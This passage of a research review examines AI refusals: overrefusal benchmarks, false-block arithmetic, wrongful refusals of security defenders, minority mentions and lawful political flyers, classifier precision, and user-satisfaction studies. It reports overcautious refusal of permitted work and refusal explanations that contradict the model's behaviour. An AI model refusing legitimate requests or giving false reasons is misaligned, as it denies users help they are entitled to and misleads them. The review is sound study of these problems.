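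A randomised trial at Facebook provides better evidence of causation. In the week after Facebook removed one of their posts, some users got a message that taught them about the rules and stressed the fairness of the platform's procedures, while others got no message. The users who got the message broke fewer rules afterwards, an effect SMGI calls "small but significant", and they filed fewer appeals. The trial can't separate the effect of fairness from that of knowledge, because people who have learned a rule can follow it more easily whatever they think of Facebook. The drop in appeals is also ambiguous, since people may stop appealing because they accept a decision or because they have given up.

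Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analysed 32 million posts on Reddit, where volunteer moderators remove posts and sometimes explain why. People who got an explanation were less likely to have another post removed. According to SMGI, the researchers estimated that explaining every removal would make further removals 20% less likely. Full comments worked better than short tags, and explanations from a bot seemed to work as well as those from a person. However, the moderators chose when to explain, so they may have given explanations to the people who looked most likely to improve.

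SMGI wants companies to adopt these methods. Katsaros, who co-wrote its guide, had worked at Facebook for seven years and Twitter for two, which gives him unusual inside knowledge of enforcement but is also a reason to read the guide's summaries with some care.

People also judge a punishment partly by who imposes it. Cai and Naderi (2024), in *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media*, presented 200 American users of Reddit and Twitter with cases of rule-breaking. When the conduct was illegal, participants thought punishment was fairer on a platform moderated by a company than on one moderated by users. They thought restorative measures, which aim to repair harm instead of punishing, were fairer for legal conduct than for illegal conduct. This gives some support to the idea that a company has more standing to act against crime than against behaviour it merely dislikes, and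 most of what overcautious AI systems block is legal.

The Twitter and Facebook studies share a flaw that would matter even more with chatbots. They count later violations on the platform, so they can't distinguish a user who quits in disgust from one who starts following the rules, and a policy that drove rule-breakers to a worse site would look like a success. A user who opens a second account might also appear to have reformed. Venkatesh, Tyler and colleagues, in *In a New Light*, mention extra accounts and private sites as ways in which users evade sanctions. About 49,000 of the accounts that qualified for the Twitter study (21%) never saw the invitation, in part because their owners had stopped logging on or had left. These missing users may include the angriest people.

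### Would fairer refusals work for AI?

Katsaros and colleagues say that how well the theory transfers from the police to private platforms is an open question. In their account, fair treatment matters because it shows people that they belong to a group and have some standing in it. People mostly want a good outcome from outsiders. A Twitter user may feel part of a community, but someone asking a chatbot about a blood test is using a company's product alone, so a courteous refusal would matter little to them.

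The police research supports this less than one might expect. In the 19 samples that measured all the relevant attitudes, people's sense of shared identity with the police, or with the community the police represent, accounted for only about a sixth of the link between fairness and legitimacy. In 11 samples, the link was no stronger among people who identified more strongly. There is also some causal evidence that fair treatment raises legitimacy by giving people a sense of power, with no role for identity. A chatbot could give its users a sense of power too, for example by letting them correct a mistaken block. Most of the identity samples are British or Australian, and no one in them was asked about a software company. Still, the lack of a community seems to be a reason to expect smaller effects from fair treatment of AI users, rather than no effects.

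Nagin and Telep's objection is weaker for AI than for the police. Users haven't grown up hearing family stories about chatbots, so a few refusals could make up much of what they know about a provider, though they do arrive with opinions about technology companies. Their point about serious crime applies better to AI, because someone trying to make a nerve agent won't stop just because the refusal was considerate. Fair procedure is more useful for rules that people don't already accept, such as a ban on violent fiction.

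The stakes also differ. In Queensland and Scotland, nearly every driver lost a few minutes and then drove away as they wanted, so those trials tested whether courtesy improves a minor nuisance. A user whose question is refused gets no answer or a weaker one, and is closer to the Twitter user who has to delete a tweet. The Twitter effects were small, and those users had followers and conversations to keep them on the site. A chatbot user has fewer such ties and can often take the same question to another company within a minute, so fair treatment has less time to have an effect.

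Chatbot refusals are also more private than moderation on Reddit. When a Reddit moderator explains a removal, other members of the community read the explanation and learn what is acceptable. Only the user sees a chatbot's refusal, unless they post a screenshot. People probably post the most absurd refusals, and the experiment with onlookers suggests that unfair treatment of a stranger can lower people's opinion of an authority. A provider could therefore lose legitimacy with people whose requests it has never refused, while only the person who asked reads its good explanations.

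It is also unclear what a provider would need to improve. Of the seven Twitter statements, feeling respected had the strongest link to overall fairness (0.64), which surprised Katsaros and colleagues because no human had spoken to these users. SMGI thinks the problem is impersonal treatment, and says people feel their cases have vanished into a "black hole of automation". But on Reddit, bots explained removals as well as humans did, so people may resent getting no reason more than they resent dealing with a machine.

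Chatbots are also polite already, which makes them more like the Scottish officers than the Queensland ones. Adding a warm paragraph to every refusal could have the effect the key messages had in Scotland, especially on someone who meets several refusals a day. A provider has more to gain where users now get almost nothing, such as when a filter cuts off a reply without a reason.

Voice is harder to provide. SMGI says that a button for submitting an appeal doesn't really give people a voice, and recommends a text box or a few questions. The Twitter answers suggest that even a text box might not be enough. The statement that Twitter had given users an *opportunity* to provide their point of view had a weaker link to overall fairness (0.42) than the statements that it had *considered* their point of view (0.55) and that it considers their feedback about the rules (0.58). This fits Thibaut and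 Walker's view that people speak up to influence the decision, although it doesn't refute Tyler's.

Letting users influence the decision carries a risk for an AI company. If a model gives a nurse the lethal dose of a drug because she explains why she needs to know it, somebody who pretends to be a nurse will get the answer too. A police officer can check a driving licence, but a chatbot usually has only the user's word. Trusted access avoids this problem for people in verified professions, but not for the patient with the blood test. A provider could let that patient dispute the block and have somebody review it later, which would help correct the filter but come too late for the patient's question.

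According to SMGI, many platforms used to hide their rules in the hope that malicious users couldn't get round rules they didn't know. SMGI believes this reduced users' trust, and advises companies to tell people exactly which rule they broke and how. This is good advice when a parent posts a photo of a naked toddler under a garden sprinkler, because parents who learn that the rule protects children from predators are usually happy to comply. It is riskier when the full reason for blocking a biology question would show someone how to rephrase it. A provider can name the category and purpose of the rule while keeping the trigger secret, but the user may then find that a slightly different wording goes through. Such inconsistency makes enforcement seem unfair, even if the rule is good.

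People may also doubt a company's motives, and no wording fixes that. Venkatesh and colleagues observe that it is sometimes hard to tell whether a social media company wants to moderate well or wants to look responsible and keep regulators away. AI users can have the same doubt about a refusal, and can also wonder whether it protects the public or saves the company embarrassment. Sometimes their suspicion will be correct. Thacher argues in *The Limits of Procedural Justice* that tactics for gaining compliance need moral and legal scrutiny as well as proof that they work. If a company blocks too much but explains its refusals well, users may stop complaining about refusals it should have withdrawn.

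## Tests of how often AI systems block harmless requests

To judge whether a company's model blocks too much, researchers usually use an overrefusal benchmark, a fixed set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. They send the prompts to the model and record what share it refuses. The results show how often users might have grounds for complaint, but they aren't evidence of backlash, users leaving or added harm, because the test doesn't involve real users.

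### How the benchmarks work

A question about how to kill a frozen computer program is a good test prompt because it sounds dangerous but is harmless. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of test to XSTest, whose 250 handwritten prompts showed that models refuse clearly safe requests if the wording looks unsafe. OR-Bench followed with 80,000 prompts, and its results for 32 models suggested that safer models also refuse more harmless requests.

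Models that refuse more harmless prompts may not, in general, give fewer harmful answers. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how many harmless prompts a model refused and how often it gave harmful answers to toxic ones. On OR-Bench, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers to 0.16% of the toxic ones. The figures for Airavata, a small Indian model, were 40.7% and 11.7%. These are older models and many of them are small, but the results are evidence against the idea that a company has to refuse harmless requests to keep its models safe.

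A benchmark score is a poor estimate of how often real users get refused. Test writers choose harmless prompts that a model is likely to refuse, and ordinary users rarely send those. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless prompts from OR-Bench, but 4.2% from XSTest and 2.8% from BOLD, a set of prompts drawn from Wikipedia. Testers also often query a model directly, without the instructions and filters that a company adds to its product.

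Test designers also have to decide what counts as a refusal. In Weidener and colleagues' test, models declined or dodged 30% of the prompts. The figure rises to 47% if it includes answers that left out important parts of what the prompt asked for. Scores are more useful for comparing models when the models faced the same prompts and judge.

### Results for 2026 models

Some models now refuse almost no harmless requests on general tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results for harmless prompts on 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without added instructions, and 0.34% with the instructions it gets on the Claude.ai chat site. The highest refusal rate among the Claude models compared was 1.54%, for Sonnet 5 on Claude.ai.

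The chat site's instructions seem worthwhile. They raised the share of harmful prompts that Fable 5.1 handled safely from 94.7% to 99.5%, but led it to refuse about one harmless prompt in 300. Anthropic ran these tests without the safety classifiers it uses in production, so the results show that the model itself rarely refuses harmless prompts, but not how often the classifiers block them.

Results for biology look very different. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task with different targets. The harmless prompt targets an ordinary human protein, such as one that cancer drugs act on. The borderline prompt targets a protein from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use prompt targets a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens.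 They sent each prompt five times to each of 19 models. They also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful, with no medical or defensive purpose.

| Model | Refused, harmless | Refused, dual-use | Refused, openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
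| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 refused every openly harmful prompt but only 3% of the harmless ones, so a model could be both safe and helpful on these prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had mostly answered, and 21 of those were harmless. Opus 4.6 already refused all the dual-use prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not have refused more of them.

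The extra refusals may still have been useful. The 15 harmful prompts stated their aims openly, but someone who really wanted a weapon would disguise the request. A stricter filter might stop disguised requests that Grok would answer, and this test can't detect that benefit. It is also debatable whether a model should refuse the dual-use prompts at all, since each describes a legitimate research task.

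The gap between companies' scores matters more to scientists than any single score. A scientist who gets a refusal from Opus 4.7 can paste the same question into Gemini and will probably get an answer, which makes switching easy and the refusal look arbitrary. A scientist whose software calls on a model at each stage of a protein design may have little choice but to switch, because one refusal can stop the whole process.

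Precision can also vary a lot between models from the same company. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models responded to biological sequences, some of them toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% of the toxins, a difference that could be due to chance, but only 6.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 didn't refuse any sequences.

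### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Suppose a company receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, so it blocks 990 harmful requests and 0.005 × 999,000 = 4,995 harmless ones. About 83% of its 5,985 blocks are mistakes, even though it classifies more than 99% of all requests correctly. The share is this high because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by 999 to one.

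More generally, let p be the share of requests that are harmful, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of harmless requests that it wrongly flags. The share of blocks that are mistakes is

f(1 − p) / [f(1 − p) + cp]

| Harmless requests wrongly flagged | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 990 | 4,995 | 83% |
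| 0.1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 0.05% | 990 | about 500 | 34% |

If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, 98% of the blocks at the 0.5% rate would be mistakes. Attempts to make a biological weapon are probably much rarer than that, so nearly everyone a biology filter blocks is likely to be innocent, even if the filter is very good.

A filter that blocks five harmless requests for each harmful one can still be worth having if the harm is a pandemic and the innocent users get a slightly weaker answer, but not if the harm is a tasteless joke. In either case, most of the people it blocks know they did nothing wrong, and the company would be wrong to treat a single block as proof of bad intent.

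Users see only their own blocks, not these totals, and those who send the most requests would have the most to complain about. At a false-block rate of 0.05% per request, someone who sends 4,000 requests a month, as a programmer using an AI agent easily might, can expect two false blocks a month. If blocks occurred at random, about 86% of such users would get at least one every month. Someone who sends 100 requests a month would get one every 20 months on average.

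However, false blocks affect some users much more than others. Suppose biologists send 1% of all requests and receive all the false blocks. An average false-block rate of 0.05% would then mean a 5% rate for biologists. A biologist who sends 4,000 requests a month would get 200 false blocks, while everyone else would get none and might not understand the complaints. Fable 5 had a similar split at launch. Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Vals AI met refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

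### Who gets blocked

AI systems wrongly refuse people in certain professions more often because their ordinary work looks like an attack. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common security flaws. The same wording could come from an owner who wants to fix the flaws or an intruder who plans to use them.

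*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models refuse real requests. It used 2,390 prompts, all for legitimate defence, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the prompts, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, an average of 12.2%. The refusal rate was 43.8% for system hardening, which means closing weak points before an attacker finds them, and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that involves little of the attackers' vocabulary.

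Models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students said they were authorised, with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team", compared with 11.6% of other prompts. When the researchers removed those phrases from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the phrases seem to have caused some of the refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models had learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. For the student, this is the reverse of the fair procedure that Tyler describes, because stating one's case makes a refusal more likely.

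All three models date from 2024, so these rates are out of date. They may also overstate outright refusals, because the count includes vague answers that avoided practical detail. Newer models may instead be too permissive. Anthropic reports as a weakness that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

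Campbell and colleagues want models to judge what a user intends. *A Content-Based Framework* instead proposes that developers judge the task by properties such as how much it would contribute to an attack, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users ask for it. This seems more workable for a chatbot that can't check who is typing, but it still blocks defenders who have a good reason for asking if the task is dangerous enough.

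There is much less evidence about clinicians, who need frank answers about suicide and self-harm. When Anthropic tested harmless prompts on that subject, Fable 5.1 refused 0.45% of them on Claude.ai. But that figure doesn't separate psychiatrists' questions from anyone else's, and it leaves out the production filters.

An average refusal rate could also hide a higher rate for speakers of less common languages. Anthropic's overall figure of 0.34% pools English with Arabic, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. If each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and all the refusals were in Hindi, Hindi speakers would face a rate of about 2.4%. There is no sign of this, but the pooled figure can't rule it out, and it includes no languages with few speakers.

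There is better evidence that *mentioning* a minority can trigger a refusal. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that referred to Jewish people and 11.5% of those that referred to Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all harmless prompts in the same dataset. An earlier Llama model refused to answer someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying its answer might seem discriminatory. The researchers didn't measure who sends such prompts, but people often write about their own background, so a rule meant to protect a group may affect its members most.

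### Lawful political speech

The tests described so far use requests that are safe to answer. Political speech such as a flyer against a government may cause trouble, but its author still has every right to write it. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a March 2026 test of ten models from six companies. The Board chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader or the government as a whole. It gave each model seven requests about each target, repeated each request five times, and collected 13,524 responses in total.

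Two of the requests were for critical material, either a protest flyer or a satirical limerick. Models refused 34% of these when the target was in a restrictive place and 14% when it was in a permissive one. The other requests didn't show this gap. Models declined to give a yes-or-no political opinion 41% of the time for both kinds of place, and they refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence.

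Refusal rates also varied widely between models around this average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% of requests for critical material about permissive places and 59% about restrictive ones. The corresponding rates were 1% and 30% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 0% and 30% for Llama 4 Maverick. GPT-5.2 refused about a quarter in both cases, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash never refused.

Some refusals also included reasons that didn't match the model's behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make a flyer against Mohammed bin Salman "or any other specific political leader", but it made one against Donald Trump and one against King Charles every time the Board asked. Someone who sees these responses has good grounds to think the rule isn't neutral. The company may not have written any such rule, since models' explanations for their refusals are unreliable. This complicates the advice to explain refusals,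 because a false explanation may damage trust more than no explanation.

The Board can't say what causes the gap. Foreign law is one possible cause, since some refusals cited laws against insulting the Thai king, although the requests came from Australia. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has strong free speech protections, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. This suggests that models may have learned to avoid certain contentious subjects regardless of local law.

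The result is based on two request templates in English. The Board tested the underlying models with the hosting companies' content filters turned off, so users of a finished chatbot may see more or fewer refusals. The Board also counted a neutral flyer as a refusal. A trust that Meta set up funds the Board, and one of the ten models was Meta's, but the Board says Meta had no role in the research.

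An earlier audit by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, gave eight models 64 lawful but controversial prompts each, on subjects such as elections, human rights and misinformation. Models refused less often than in a similar exercise in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral were the most open, and Alibaba's was the most restrictive on sensitive issues. With only 64 prompts per model, a refusal rate of 10% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

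Every model except DeepSeek's was more likely to argue a position in the abstract than to write a social media post about it. The Oversight Board similarly found that most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. Models seem most likely to refuse to write text that people might use in public, which is also the text that matters most to someone who wants to take part in politics.

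### Are filters becoming more precise?

A company can block fewer harmless requests by letting more harmful ones through, so a drop in complaints doesn't prove that its filter has improved. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* provides some evidence of real improvement. In the company's first tests of a new kind of classifier, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary users' requests didn't rise by a statistically significant amount. However, the refusal rate on real traffic, 0.38%, was still high enough to be a practical problem.

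*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for the next version. That figure includes correct refusals, so the false-block rate should be no higher. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new version also resists jailbreaks better than the old one.

The new version works in two stages. First, a probe that takes little compute reads the model's internal activity during every exchange. Only exchanges that look suspicious go to a more powerful classifier, which evaluates the reply in the context of the whole conversation. If the probe flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the classifier flags 1% of those, the system blocks 0.05% of harmless exchanges, instead of the 5% that the probe alone would block. The classifier can also be slow and thorough, because it checks so little of the traffic.

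Progress hasn't been steady. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic gave it a new classifier that flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. Fable 5.1 reversed some of this in September, blocking significantly less defensive coding work than Fable 5. Its classifiers still caught essentially all the harmful examples in Anthropic's own test.

Some of that gain may come from a narrower rule instead of a more accurate filter. Anthropic now lets all Fable 5.1 users look for vulnerabilities in source code because it thinks this helps defenders more than attackers, who often don't have the source code. A test on which the filter gets a perfect score also can't show whether it has become slightly worse at catching harder cases. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 because Anthropic gave the more capable model a wider safety margin.

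## Experiments and votes on how people judge refusals

People dislike it when an AI system refuses their requests. In one experiment, they were less satisfied with refusals than with made-up answers, even though they could tell that the made-up answers were less accurate than true ones. But how much they mind depends on what the refusal says and how much help comes with it. Most of the studies below measure satisfaction, which is evidence only about the first step from a blocked request to added harm. A few track what people did next, and none measures harm.

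### Five replies to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the US try four chatbots each. Participants put two ready-made questions to each chatbot, such as how to light a fire without matches. For one question the researchers gave them a harmless motive, such as a camping trip, and for the other a malicious one, such as destroying evidence. The model GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance:

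1. a flat refusal
2. a refusal with a reason
3. a redirection, which declined but offered related information
4. a partial answer, which gave general information but nothing specific enough to act on
5. a full answer

Participants rated each reply they saw on scales from 1 to 7, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings. These are the averages:

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Would keep using |
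|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 2.30 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 5.49 |
| Partial answer | 4.11 | 3.41 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.61 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.57 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Flat refusal | 2.07 | 5.15 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 2.51 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, and a partial answer lowered it by 1.41. The partial answer thus avoided about 59% of the loss, while giving a reason for the refusal avoided only 22%.

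The partial answer has a serious drawback because it had no indication that anything was left out. Zheng and colleagues describe it as creating an illusion of compliance. Participants still rated it about as transparent as the refusal that included a reason. It resembles the hidden limit on Fable 5, which drew protests once people learned of it. Ratings given before people learn of an omission can't capture that reaction.

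Some of the partial answer's advantage may even come from concealing what it left out. The redirection also offered information, but it declined openly and scored 1.3 points lower on satisfaction. Alternatively, the partial answer may just have been closer to what the person asked for. The experiment didn't include a partial answer that disclosed its omissions, which would have separated the two explanations.

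Each participant saw only one partial answer, and regular users may become less tolerant. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) interviewed six people who used chatbots for mental health support and ten mental health professionals. One user said that soft refusals feel gentler to newcomers but come to seem like camouflage. She preferred hard refusals because she then knew that something she had said was triggering the system. One interview can't show how common this view is.

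Adding up the coefficients in Zheng and colleagues' more detailed regression shows that people with a malicious motive rated a flat refusal about 1.1 points more ethically appropriate than people with a harmless one did, and a full answer about 0.3 points less appropriate. They were also about 0.7 points more satisfied with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that users' motives had a negligible effect. On average, a malicious motive raised the appropriateness rating by only 0.07 points, but this average hides the effect because a malicious motive made refusals look better and full answers look worse, as one would expect.

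(The paper says the opposite, that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals. It reads this from individual coefficients, which the design can't separate. The regression includes a variable for whether the chatbot made the right decision, and the motive and the reply together already determine that. Only the sums are meaningful.)

The type of reply still mattered more than the motive. But participants did distinguish between deserved and undeserved refusals, which is a problem for providers because most of the people a biology filter blocks are probably innocent.

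The participants were role-playing and had nothing at stake. Their questions included some that hardly any current model would refuse, such as "How do vaccines work?" The results therefore concern overrefusal, and people might react quite differently if a chatbot refused to help someone build a bomb.

### When reasons help

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) had earlier compared four styles of refusal: brief, factual, opinionated and diverting. One study covered things the model couldn't do, and another covered things its policies ruled out. Brief refusals without a reason scored significantly worse on frustration, usefulness, appropriateness and relevance. Participants generally appreciated the diverting style, which steered them towards something else. In Zheng's experiment, redirecting people worked about as well as giving a reason, but both worked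 much less well than a partial answer.

Giving reasons for refusals may stop helping as refusals become more frequent. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the US 18 questions each, with replies from an AI system. Each participant saw zero, two or four refusals. The refusals either gave no reason or gave a short one, such as that the system couldn't find enough relevant information. Half of the other replies were true and half were false.

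In Nahar's study, giving a reason raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale among people who saw two refusals, but only from 1.24 to 1.41 among people who saw four. The smaller increase could be due to chance. This pattern fits Sensenig and Brehm's experiment, in which students resisted most when they expected more orders to follow. A scientist whose work repeatedly triggers a filter may be little more satisfied by even a good explanation. However, the refusals in Nahar's study were about missing knowledge. A safety reason could work better, because users can see whom the refusal protects, or worse, because it can sound like an accusation.

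At the end, participants rated the whole system on 13 items, which covered trust, usefulness and whether they intended to use it. Refusals made no detectable difference to the average rating. With about 120 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a drop of a tenth of a point, but probably not one of half a point. However, people who strongly disliked uncertainty rated the refusing systems 0.41 points lower than the one that never refused.

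In Zheng's experiment, by contrast, willingness to keep using the chatbot was three points lower after a flat refusal than after a full answer. Timing probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Zheng and colleagues asked right after the refusal, while Nahar's participants had seen at least 14 other replies before rating the system. If so, far fewer people will leave than say they will just after a refusal.

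Nahar's systems also gave people little reason to value refusals, because half of the answers a system gave were false whether or not it refused some questions. A system that refused only when it would otherwise have been wrong might have gained some trust.

Tang and colleagues found a similar effect of time. They asked 53 users and mental health professionals to rate the psychological effect of refusals in example conversations, from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). The average rating was 3.49 for the short term and 4.07 for the long term. One interviewee had been angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later thought it had done the right thing. However, he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre, and people without such access often found these referrals useless.

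The reasons given in refusals have changed since most of this research began. For *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models, from early 2024 releases to recent ones. In 70% of refusals, the stated reason was that the request was harmful, illegal or otherwise wrong. Another 23% included no reason, and 6% cited the company's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but those from early 2026 did so in 4% or fewer.

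Li and colleagues didn't test how people react to this style, but Tang's interviews suggest that some will take it badly. The users Tang interviewed preferred refusals that gave the system's limits as the reason. One liked an apology from the companion app Replika for still learning how to talk about the topic. Another told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, and it replied that he should see a doctor. He started to wonder what the system would do with the things he had told it.

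Blaming the system for a refusal is honest only when the system is the cause. If a company has banned a topic, a message saying that the model hasn't learned to discuss it yet is false, even if people respond well to it.

### Votes between two chatbots

On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask their own questions, read answers from two models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single question. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted answers by type with 88% accuracy.

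A model makes an *ethical refusal* when it declines because of safety, law or propriety, and a *technical refusal* when it can't do what was asked, such as look up today's gold price.

| Reply | Share of all replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
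| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Some of these replies competed with another refusal. Against a normal answer, ethical refusals won only 4% of the time and technical refusals 13%. Answers with an ethical warning won 27%, so voters minded ethical comments much less when they also got an answer.

Pasch estimates that an ethical refusal lowers a model's chance of winning by 37.5 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.4, after adjusting for the models involved and the length of their replies. This *refusal penalty* is large for each refusal but has little effect on a model's overall win rate. A model that refuses 2.7% of prompts on ethical grounds would lose about one percentage point overall (0.027 × 37.5).

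Pasch suggests that people accept a technical limit but feel judged by an ethical refusal. That is plausible, but the two kinds of refusal also respond to different kinds of requests. Someone who asks for today's gold price may know that a model without internet access can't provide it, and so distrust a rival model that gives a figure. The same person has no such reason to distrust a rival model that tells a rude joke when asked.

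Voters seemed more tolerant when the request was clearly sensitive. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when OpenAI's moderation tool flagged the prompt and 7% when it didn't. The rate was 15% for prompts about illegal activity and 17% for hate speech, though there were only 41 hate speech prompts. The tool did not flag 70% of the prompts that led to ethical refusals. Many of those prompts were about things like light-hearted jokes or cheating in video games.

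These results may overstate how tolerant voters are of such refusals. When the prompt was about illegal activity, 51% of the contests ended in a tie, probably because the other model had often refused too, so there was no full answer for voters to prefer. Pasch's figures for sensitive prompts don't separate the contests in which both models refused from the rest.

The evidence on wording is also weaker than it first appears. Among ethical refusals, those one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher. But the difference across all replies was 7.9 points, so voters may like long replies whether or not they contain a good explanation. Refusals that stayed closer to the prompt's subject also did better, by 1.6 points per standard deviation. Zheng's experiment is better evidence that wording matters, because the researchers assigned the replies.

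A vote records only the voter's preference. Someone who asks how to get into a locked car will probably vote for the model that explains it, and the car's owner has no vote. A lost vote is therefore poor evidence that the refusal was a mistake. It is also poor evidence that users would leave the service, because voting for a different answer requires no sacrifice or commitment.

The models in these contests are also more than two years old. Some current models refuse almost no harmless requests on general tests, so their remaining refusals may be easier to defend. But people who are rarely refused may resent each refusal more. Nobody seems to have repeated Pasch's analysis with models from 2026.

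### How strictness could shift the market

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website, now called LMArena, to study competition between models. They built a discrete choice model. This kind of model assumes that people pick whatever is worth most to them, and works backwards from their choices to what they value. The reasoning has four steps:

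1. A user decides whether to ask something safe or something risky, which a model might refuse.
2. The user compares two models' replies and picks the better one, so both quality and refusals count.
3. From many such choices, the researchers estimate how much people want to ask risky questions and how good they find each model.
4. The researchers then change the refusal policies in the model and see what happens to market shares.

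Researchers found that proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but also refused more. Their refusals allowed weaker open-source models to compete for the risky prompts. If a government made every model follow the same refusal policy, the proprietary models could gain even more of the market.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose an answer from the leading model is worth 2, an answer from its open-source rival is worth 1, and a refusal is worth nothing. A fifth of prompts are risky. The leader refuses 60% of those and the rival refuses 10%, while neither refuses any safe prompts. A model's expected value v is the share of prompts it answers multiplied by the worth of an answer. In a common version of the choice model, the leader's share is

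1 / (1 + e^−(v₁ − v₂))

where v₁ is the leader's value and v₂ the rival's. For safe prompts the difference is 2 − 1 = 1, which gives the leader 73%. For risky prompts the leader is worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the rival 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the leader gets only 48%, even though its answers are twice as good.

| Policy on risky prompts | Leader's share of risky prompts | Leader's share of all prompts |
|---|---|---|
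| Leader refuses 60%, rival 10% | 48% | 68% |
| Both refuse 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Both refuse 10% | 71% | 73% |

A uniform rule helps the leader whether it is strict or lenient, because it removes the rival's only advantage. The example keeps the number of risky prompts fixed, but in Kireyev and Vitorino's model, users can also respond to refusals by sending fewer of them, which would be a benefit of strictness if the prompts were dangerous.

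This comes closest of the research on votes to describing displacement, but it is a prediction about market shares, not a record of people switching. A voter on the site sees both answers for free, while a real customer would have to find the other model, perhaps pay for it, and do without a saved history.

Real customers can also split their requests. Someone might keep a ChatGPT subscription for work and use an open-weight model for violent fiction. OpenAI would lose the risky requests but not the customer, so a count of cancellations would miss the displacement. A uniform rule might prevent some switching between the companies it covers, but it wouldn't bind someone running an uncensored model at home.

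### What people do after a refusal

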